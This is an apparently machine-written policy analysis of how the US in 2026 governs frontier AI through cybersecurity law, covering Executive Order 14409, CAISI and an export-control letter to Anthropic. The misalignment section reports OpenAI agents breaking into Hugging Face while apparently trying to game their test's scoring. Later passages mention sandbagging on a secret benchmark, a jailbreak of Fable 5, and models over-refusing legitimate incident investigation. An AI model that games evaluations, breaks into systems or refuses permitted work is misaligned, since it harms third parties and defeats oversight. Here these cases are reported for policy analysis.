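# Cybersecurity Law as the Main Route into Regulating Frontier AI

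## Security powers and the agencies that hold them

Cybersecurity law is the set of statutes, orders and agency rules that a government uses to protect computer networks and the services that depend on them. In 2026 the United States began to apply it, along with export controls, infrastructure protection and government purchasing rules, to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are security authorities, meaning legal powers that protect national security, computer networks or critical infrastructure and that lawmakers did not write for AI. A dedicated AI statute, by contrast, is a law passed specifically to govern AI developers or models. When the Congressional Research Service published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026, federal bills to require the evaluation of certain models before release were still proposals.

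Caitlin Clarke and Peyton Kelleher of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy think the administration is pursuing AI governance "primarily through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure, procurement, and related policy mechanisms" rather than building a regulatory regime for AI.

### What "AI security" can mean

Much of what officials call AI security does not regulate AI, and some of it protects AI companies from theft. A trained model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model with enough computing power. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry to secure data centers and advanced AI technology.

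Other work under the same label uses AI to defend networks, by having models search software for flaws so that engineers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Most of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concerns this kind of work. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reviewed a leaked draft of the order and found that most of it directed the government to harden its own systems.

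Security law is used to govern AI models when an official relies on a security authority to decide, or at least influence, which models a company releases, when, and to whom. Only this use puts the government between a developer and its customers, and it is the only one at issue in the argument over a "main route" into AI regulation. In practice, the same measure can both protect systems and govern models. If a developer lets agencies try a model before release, the agencies can use the time to patch their own software and can also press the developer to delay the release.

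### Claude Mythos and the White House

The change of course began on April 7, 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these flaws were in every major operating system and every major web browser, and the model found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos found several flaws and chained them into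 an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could make repairs first. *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, took it seriously enough to call an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial firms, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

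The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that on his first day back in office Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations, and that weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In December 2025 Trump signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would override state AI laws. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* discusses this history alongside the June 2026 order.

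Discussion of AI regulation changed quickly after Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing scheme modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Week's *AI* counts Mythos as the first of three causes of the change, and Axios noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities by May.

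Sources disagree about how far policy moved. Axios described a "sea change", while CSIS concluded that worry about Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach, since the June order made participation voluntary for developers. That is a fair reading of the order, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic by letter later that month, which led to the company's Fable and Mythos models going offline. The administration still generally preferred voluntary terms, but it had shown that it would compel a single company when alarmed.

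### The ladder of legal instruments

An official who wants to act on a frontier model has several instruments, which differ in who can issue them, how long they take and whom they bind.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How fast | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Often years; many bills never pass | Anyone within its terms, companies included |
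| Regulation | An agency, under a power from Congress | Usually months or years | Anyone within its terms |
| Interim final rule | An agency, under a power from Congress | Can take effect at once; public comment comes afterward | Anyone within its terms |
| Executive order | The president | On signature | Federal officials and agencies; private parties mostly indirectly |
| Agency directive | An agency with authority over others, such as CISA | Days or weeks | The agencies it covers |
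| Letter to one company | The Commerce Department, for export controls | Immediately | The company that receives it |

Lower-level legal instruments get their authority from higher-level ones, so an agency can issue a rule or a binding letter only if a statute authorizes it to.

Ordinary rulemaking is slow by design. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must publish a notice of the proposed rule, accept written comments from interested people, and publish the final text 30 days before it takes effect. A 1998 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists these steps. The process has grown longer over the decades. An agency may skip the proposal and comments if it finds "good cause", meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Agencies Continue to Use Good Cause and Other Mechanisms*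 (2026) documents that agencies still do so.

Agencies often rely on this exception when they issue interim final rules. *Procedures for Noncontroversial and Expedited Rulemaking* describes how the agency puts the rule into force, then invites comments and commits to modifying it in light of them. Seidenfeld (2024), in the *Administrative Law Review*, argues that skipping the comments avoids the harm of delay but makes the rule less likely to serve the public interest. This trade-off hardly arises for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from these rulemaking requirements.

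An executive order is much quicker than legislation, but weaker than it looks. The president has no general power to command private citizens or companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an order has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute supplies the authority, and it usually affects private people only indirectly. The standard example is the *Youngstown* case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* adds that Congress can pass a law to override an order that rests on powers it delegated, but not one that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. Executive Order 14409 fits these limits. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting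 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), consists of deadlines for agencies and a voluntary framework for developers.

Directives apply within the government. The best-known are the Binding Operational Directives of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which set rules for how civilian federal agencies protect their systems. In one directive, CISA ordered agencies to replace network devices that had reached the end of their service life. A company that sells to the government will notice such a directive but has no duty to obey it.

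The lowest rung of the ladder is a letter to a single company. In export control, the Commerce Department sends a firm an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a license for specified exports. The letter takes effect without a proposal, comment period or waiting time, and only the recipient has to know its terms. It is by far the fastest measure on the ladder and involves the fewest people in the decision.

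### Who holds the powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It decides which of these need a license to leave the country, and it grants or refuses the licenses.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. It is part of the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to receive special handling. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, systems such as power, water, finance and communications whose failure would seriously harm a country.

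Treasury is a less obvious member of the group. It manages public money and oversees the financial system, and Bessent "does not directly oversee AI testing", according to Axios. But the June order gave his department the lead in a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw no clear reason to choose Treasury over CISA, and suggested that Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos might explain the choice. CSIS worried that the offices with most of the government's technical knowledge of cybersecurity had become consultants. By mid-June, Axios reported, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed over which of them should handle AI.

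The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the only one of these bodies whose main business is AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of their models, focusing on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center now uses that longer name, which matches a September 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

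CAISI is also the least secure of these bodies. No statute sets out its responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration can rearrange it at will. The current administration has begun to do so. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials to report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A month later the Associated Press found that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the AP story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

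### Misuse and misalignment

Most of these agencies exist to deal with adversaries such as spies, criminals and hostile states. This focus matters because AI models can cause harm in two quite different ways.

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model. An extortion gang might use a model to find an unpatched flaw in a hospital's network, break in and lock the patient records. The June order addresses such cases by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

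Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, without any attacker directing it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (models that act on their own through software tools), a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test awarded its scores. The same break-in would have been misuse if a criminal had told the agents to attack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) observed that the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing hacking ability only weeks after rogue agents had breached companies.

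A test of hacking ability is somewhat relevant to both dangers, because a model needs the skill whether a person directs the attack or the model starts it on its own. But a high score doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything. The Congressional Research Service notes "an apparent shift in focus" in federal policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

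### The claim in four premises

There are signs that the administration means to stay on this path. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force on AI, and its report is to recommend how agencies can respond better under powers they already hold, according to Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. The claim that security law is the main route into regulating frontier AI, with the strengths and weaknesses that people attribute to it, rests on four premises:

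1. Security powers already reach frontier models, so that officials can act on a model or its developer without a new law.
2. Governments use these powers more than they use dedicated AI statutes.
3. Security powers are faster than new legislation, and companies, officials and voters accept them more readily.
4. Security powers miss risks that are not security risks, misalignment above all.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. The second depends heavily on what one counts, because a single letter that takes a model off the market may matter more than a dozen reporting duties that change nothing. The third combines two claims that may conflict. A letter to one company is fast because nobody else has a say in it, but people who had no say may be slow to accept the result. The fourth is compatible with the others, since security law could be the main route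 into AI regulation and still fail to address some of the dangers that made people want regulation.

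## The June 2026 executive order and its test of hacking ability

Only section 3 of Executive Order 14409 concerns the release of AI models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary procedure for developers whose models do well on the test. The agencies must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

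### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

The procedure starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks on which testers score models. According to the text in the Federal Register, this one has to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which presumably means skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The benchmark is classified. Trump gave no reason in the order, but at least two are plausible. The tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to score badly on purpose.

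Because the test is secret, developers can't run it themselves to see how a model would do. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government chooses how much to tell them. Companies wanted to know early whether models still in development were likely to fall under the procedure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

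The director of the NSA then sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Read strictly, the order has the director set only the threshold, and a later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. The lobbying firm BGR reads the order as giving the director the final say on whether a model is covered. This is probably how it works in practice, since few people outside the NSA could apply a secret threshold. The order doesn't set a deadline for answering developers or let them appeal the answer.

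The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. During this time, rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply, because a leak from the government would do as much damage as a theft from the developer.

The order counts the 30 days back from a covered model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These are organizations that get the model before everyone else so they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Many accounts get the 30 days wrong. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) counted them back from the model's public release, and Breaking Defense (2026) counted them back from "publication".

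Suppose a developer hands a model to the government on March 1. The developer could give it to its partners on March 31 and release it to the public once they had finished their repairs, perhaps in May or June. The order puts no limit on this second stage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, went to partners without any public release. If a developer planned to skip the partners and sell the model to everyone at once, the order would give no date from which to count back to the government handover.

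The government has sole or nearly sole access to the model during the first stage. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit for government records, calls the access "exclusive", as does *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI. The order doesn't use that word, but exclusivity is a reasonable inference from the sequence of stages.

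The order neither mentions nor requires a verdict when the 30 days end, and no score counts against release. The threshold determines which models enter the procedure, not which ones are safe to sell. The government learns early what the model can do and gets some time to prepare for it.

Finally, the developer chooses partners in collaboration with the government. The stated aims are "secure innovation" and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. In another section, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so the partners need not all be as large as Apple or JPMorganChase.

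The order has no rule for what happens if the two sides disagree about a partner. Before June, the developers chose their own partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that officials would now have to sign off on the developers' lists of partners. In the same report, a White House official said participation was voluntary and denied that the government approves releases.

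### What a hacking threshold catches

A covered frontier model is a model whose hacking ability, measured by the classified benchmark, reaches the threshold the NSA's director has set. Its size, cost, number of users and other abilities make no difference. Protect Democracy complains that the order leaves the term undefined. That is true in the usual sense, because Trump delegated the definition to an official who may keep it secret.

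Most earlier attempts to single out powerful models relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, and a government can publish the limit without revealing sensitive information. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit misses a growing number of capable models, while it may still cover large models that are harmless.

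A threshold could instead depend on broad capability, covering any model that matches the best ones across a wide range of tasks. This can catch dangers that nobody thought to list, but it is hard to agree on which tasks count and how close to the best a model must be.

Testing for hacking skill measures one danger directly. There is little reason to ignore a model that can break into a hospital's network just because it was cheap to train. But testers can measure the skill only once the model exists, and their results depend on how thorough they are. A model with good software tools and plenty of time will usually find more flaws than the same model in a hurried test, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

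The definition of a covered model may have changed since June. In August officials finished the voluntary framework that the order required. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. None of these conditions appears in the order as such. The same people said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

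Three imaginary models show how much depends on the wording. The first is closed, so customers can use it only through its developer's servers. It can chain several flaws into a complete takeover of a computer, as Mythos Preview did. It would pass the order's threshold unless the NSA set that threshold absurdly high, and it would very likely meet the August conditions too. The order was written with this kind of model in mind, and the model's developer can use every step of the procedure.

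The second model has expert knowledge of virology and could guide a novice through dangerous work on a pathogen, but it is bad at hacking. It is therefore not a covered frontier model under the order, even if it could help someone kill many people. The August wording might cover it, since a biological weapon is a national security risk. But the order's benchmark tests only hacking, and nobody has reported a second benchmark for biology.

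General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so one that is outstanding at biology will often be good at writing code too, and the hacking test would happen to catch it. The test is more likely to miss a specialized model trained on genetic data. Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Trump's order has no equivalent.

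The third model hacks as well as the first, but its developer plans to publish the weights for anyone to download. The order would cover it because the threshold depends on hacking ability, not on how a model is released. The August framework reportedly would not cover it. Axios' sources said that the framework leaves out open models and states explicitly that nothing in it restricts them after release. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO the same, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

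This exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk alone. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block a customer who misuses it, but nobody can recall published weights, and skilled users can train the safeguards out of them. The case for a review before release is, if anything, stronger for open models.

The practical case for the exemption is better. Dahlkamp and colleagues pointed out that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. Many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to volunteer for tests by the NSA. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Still, that argument doesn't justify exempting an American developer with a dangerous open model.

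Not all American companies that publish model weights are pleased to be exempt. Some were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

Another gap is that the 30 days depend on a planned release, so a developer that uses a powerful model only internally has no date to report. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, would close this gap by making systems subject to disclosure at any stage of development if they reach the state of the art under the order's benchmark.

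### The disclaimer and the May draft

Section 3(c) made the rest acceptable to developers. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and no official can cite section 3 to justify punishing the refusal.

The disclaimer limits how people may read section 3, but it does not prohibit licensing under other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor noted that the disclaimer "does not speak to export controls" and thought a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order. Section 5 also contains the usual statement that an executive order creates no rights enforceable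 in court, so a developer who felt coerced could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

The order does little by itself to support the claim that security powers already apply to frontier models. It invites developers to cooperate but doesn't compel them to do anything. An invitation needs little legal authority, and Trump cited no particular statute for the order, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". The order does give officials a way to learn about a model early enough to use a power they hold under some other law.

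The disclaimer was already in the draft that Trump was due to sign on May 21, so it was not a late concession to industry. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published that draft, which has the same disclaimer word for word. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

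David Sacks, the president's former chief adviser on AI, had raised objections the night before. According to Gizmodo, citing Politico, Sacks argued that developers were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. Other reports said the problem was that several chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, who wanted more oversight of frontier models, had urged Trump to sign the order.

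Trump signed the final version in private on June 2. The main change from the draft was to cut government access before release to partners from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR. BGR also noted a smaller change, which requires officials to consult the Commerce Secretary instead of going straight to the director of NIST.

Neither change affected the benchmark, the NSA's role or the joint choice of partners. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought that Sacks had delayed the order without changing much in it. A comparison of the two texts supports his view. Two months matter a lot to a company in a close race, but the order kept the structure that Sacks had objected to.

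### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The government was testing unreleased models before the order. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Biden, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026 brought the number of developers with agreements to five.

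These agreements cover more than the order does. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) lists evaluations before release, further assessment afterward and joint research on AI security. Evaluators from across the government can take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some on models the public had never seen.

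Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model refuses many requests to write an attack, so testers who use only that version learn how well the refusals work but may learn little about the full ability an attacker gets by finding a way around them.

CAISI's work also covers biological and chemical weapons, so the government could test the hypothetical virology model under one of these agreements even though the order doesn't cover it. But CAISI cannot keep such a model off the market. The agreements are contracts that developers chose to sign, and they provide for sharing results to encourage "voluntary product improvements". Because no statute gives it authority, CAISI can only report its findings to the developer and to other agencies, some of which can compel action.

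The order did not end these agreements, but it gave the NSA the decisive judgment about hacking ability and left CAISI's parent agency with a consulting role. Reuters reported in October that CAISI plays a part in the new framework, but did not describe that part. By then, CAISI's position in the Commerce Department had weakened. About six months earlier, according to the same report, Lutnick had invited the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser to manage the center jointly.

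### The unpublished August framework

Officials had until August 1 to design the framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline. Some reviews went ahead in the meantime. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. Semafor expected the framework to resemble these evaluations.

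Accounts differ on how much the companies knew in advance. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor was told that these companies and Meta had not seen the details by the morning of August 4. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

That day the White House briefed staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms, though a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Nolan reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. Forlini was less sure that it was final, because people at the meeting talked about a further event.

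The public knows the contents only through people who attended or heard about the meeting. Besides the three conditions for a covered model, they described how the government would handle a model during the 30 days. Officials would keep it in a high-security environment and log in detail everyone who used it. A mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, would review it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing a model near launch makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix any serious problems.

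Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which the order itself does not do. But the phrase is secondhand and could refer to government employees.

The administration has not published the framework. The order makes the benchmark secret and, according to Axios, the threshold as well. The framework isn't classified, but the official who confirmed its completion said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that outsiders did not know which trusted partners would get early access, or whether these could include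 foreign governments. Developers who missed the briefing had to decide whether to take part without being able to read the terms.

On August 7, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to ask four agencies for the text, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing partners and the legal basis. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. It sued on September 1, after the agencies had produced nothing. Two weeks later, the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

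The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to Protect Democracy saying it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework still appears to be unpublished.

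## When a voluntary review works as a license

Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review. Whether a developer can decline it in practice depends on how officials treat a company that refuses them, and events in June 2026 provide some evidence of this.

Under a licensing system, a person needs permission before acting, an authority can refuse it, and anyone who acts without it faces punishment. Federal approval of new medicines works this way. A manufacturer has to apply before selling a drug, the Food and Drug Administration can reject the application, and selling an unapproved drug is illegal.

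Other kinds of regulation have only some of these features. A food company doesn't usually need permission to sell a new product, but regulators can order a recall if it makes people ill. Companies planning a large merger in the United States have to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and they face fines if they close the deal early. But officials can't refuse a merger themselves and have to ask a court to stop it.

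A de facto license is a process that is voluntary on paper but that a developer cannot in practice skip before releasing a model. Even when officials have no legal power to refuse a release, they may have other ways to hurt a company that ignores them, in which case a request to wait works much like a refusal.

It is hard to prove that a voluntary review works as a license, because companies that take part out of fear behave like those that take part willingly. In May, before Trump signed the order, people at the top AI companies told Axios that they wanted to get defensive tools to the people who protect networks, and that they also saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". The best evidence of a de facto license would be a developer that refused a review and suffered as a result.

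### The letter of June 12

The closest example is Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department. On June 12, the company received a letter from the department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest and most powerful models. The company said the government ordered it to suspend all access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

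The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thought it most likely relied on its export regulations and its power to send a company an "is-informed" letter. Until then, it had used such letters in the AI field to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lawyers can dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export, but Anthropic had no time to settle this before complying.

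The order took effect immediately, and within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone, even though the letter mentioned only foreign nationals.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to a letter from five senators that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August. A ban on users in foreign countries would have been fairly easy to apply, because an online service can usually estimate a user's country from their internet address. A ban on foreign nationals is much harder to apply, because it covers a Canadian student in Ohio but not an American on holiday in Paris, and a check based on internet addresses would get both wrong.

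Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the model's developer may never deal with them directly. Anthropic could perhaps have built a system to collect and check passports, but not in one evening. The only way to be sure that no foreign national was using the models was to turn them off.

An export power, which ordinarily doesn't restrict sales to Americans in the United States, thus took two products away from American customers. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control reaching a developer's foreign employees could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government.

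### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Both sides agree that an outside tester found one in Fable 5, but they disagree about how serious it was and whether Anthropic behaved responsibly.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used the export control as a last resort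 after the company refused.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before Fable's release, and that they were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The two stories are partly compatible, since Anthropic could have been right that the flaw was minor and still have refused a government request, as Sacks said it did. A narrow jailbreak works for a limited range of requests, while a general one would give an attacker most of what the model can do. Every frontier model has probably had narrow jailbreaks, so if one is enough to justify taking a model off the market, officials could justify withdrawing almost any model.

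On the government's account, Fable was dangerous because of what it could do for an attacker. Other models with comparable hacking skills would be dangerous for the same reason, but the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on them, according to Rozenshtein. This counts against the claim that capability alone explains the letter. It fits better with Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had been asked to act and wouldn't.

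The control could also have been retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting with the company since February and was trying to label it a "supply chain risk". After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein thought that to Anthropic, the control looked like an overreaction at best and part of the same vendetta at worst. Hegseth's remark made that suspicion harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the Commerce Department acted out of spite.

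The jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, and neither account, as Rozenshtein relays it, explains why the letter also covered Mythos 5. Officials may have worried about the Mythos line's stronger hacking abilities, or they may have wanted more leverage.

### Eighteen days without the models

On June 26, two weeks after the letter, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners. Four days later it fully lifted the controls on both models. The senators' letter describes those eighteen days as a negotiation "outside of public view".

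That description makes it hard to say what Anthropic gave in return. One small clue is that partners who use a model to repair their own systems regained access before the general public did, the sequence the June order recommends for new models. But the dates are consistent with a change in Fable's safeguards, a promise about future releases or a simple change of mind at the Commerce Department.

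The senators suspected that officials had been demanding changes to models. They asked what legal authority the administration had for any modifications it "stipulated" to a developer, formally or informally, particularly when officials raised the prospect of an export control if the developer didn't comply. They also asked how officials recorded such demands. Congress can't easily oversee unwritten conditions, and other developers can't learn from them.

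More than 80 cybersecurity executives protested the control in a letter, and five Democratic senators also objected. The senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials on August 3, including Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross, and gave them 30 days to answer nine questions.

Several of these questions amount to a list of what a normal licensing system would have told developers in advance. The senators asked:

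- what standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous
- which officials make the decision, and under which laws
- how they tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
- how a company can present technical evidence, get a decision by a deadline and appeal against it

The senators' main argument about the June control was that customers need predictability. A bank or power company that builds its systems around an American model needs to know that the model will still be available next week. If officials can remove it without notice, for reasons they don't publish, some customers will choose a Chinese model instead. The senators did not say the control was wrong. They accepted that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns" and complained that it had been too passive in other respects.

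They offered two pieces of evidence. The share price of a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June suspension. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim used a Chinese model for its investigation because American models kept refusing to help.

The share price is weak evidence, since it could have risen for other reasons and shows only what investors expected. The second example has little direct connection to export controls. American models refuse such work because their developers have trained them to be careful about hacking. The senators argued that developers who fear a secretive government will train their models to refuse even more. This seems plausible, but one investigation can't show that it has happened.

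Anthropic was open to giving the government power over releases. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein presumed that Amodei did not have in mind a letter without standards, based on disputed facts.

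### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but did not release it to the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. It added, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." Only a small group of trusted partners could use the model, and OpenAI had told the government who they were.

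Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and said it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". He added that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the model the next day, thirteen days after the preview. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes both events in his August article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

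The delay was short and may have been useful, since it gave the partners almost two weeks to look for flaws before criminals could use the same model. Still, before the framework for voluntary reviews existed, a company with a finished product and a planned launch waited because officials asked it to, and released the product once they were satisfied.

### The September accord and the SI Force
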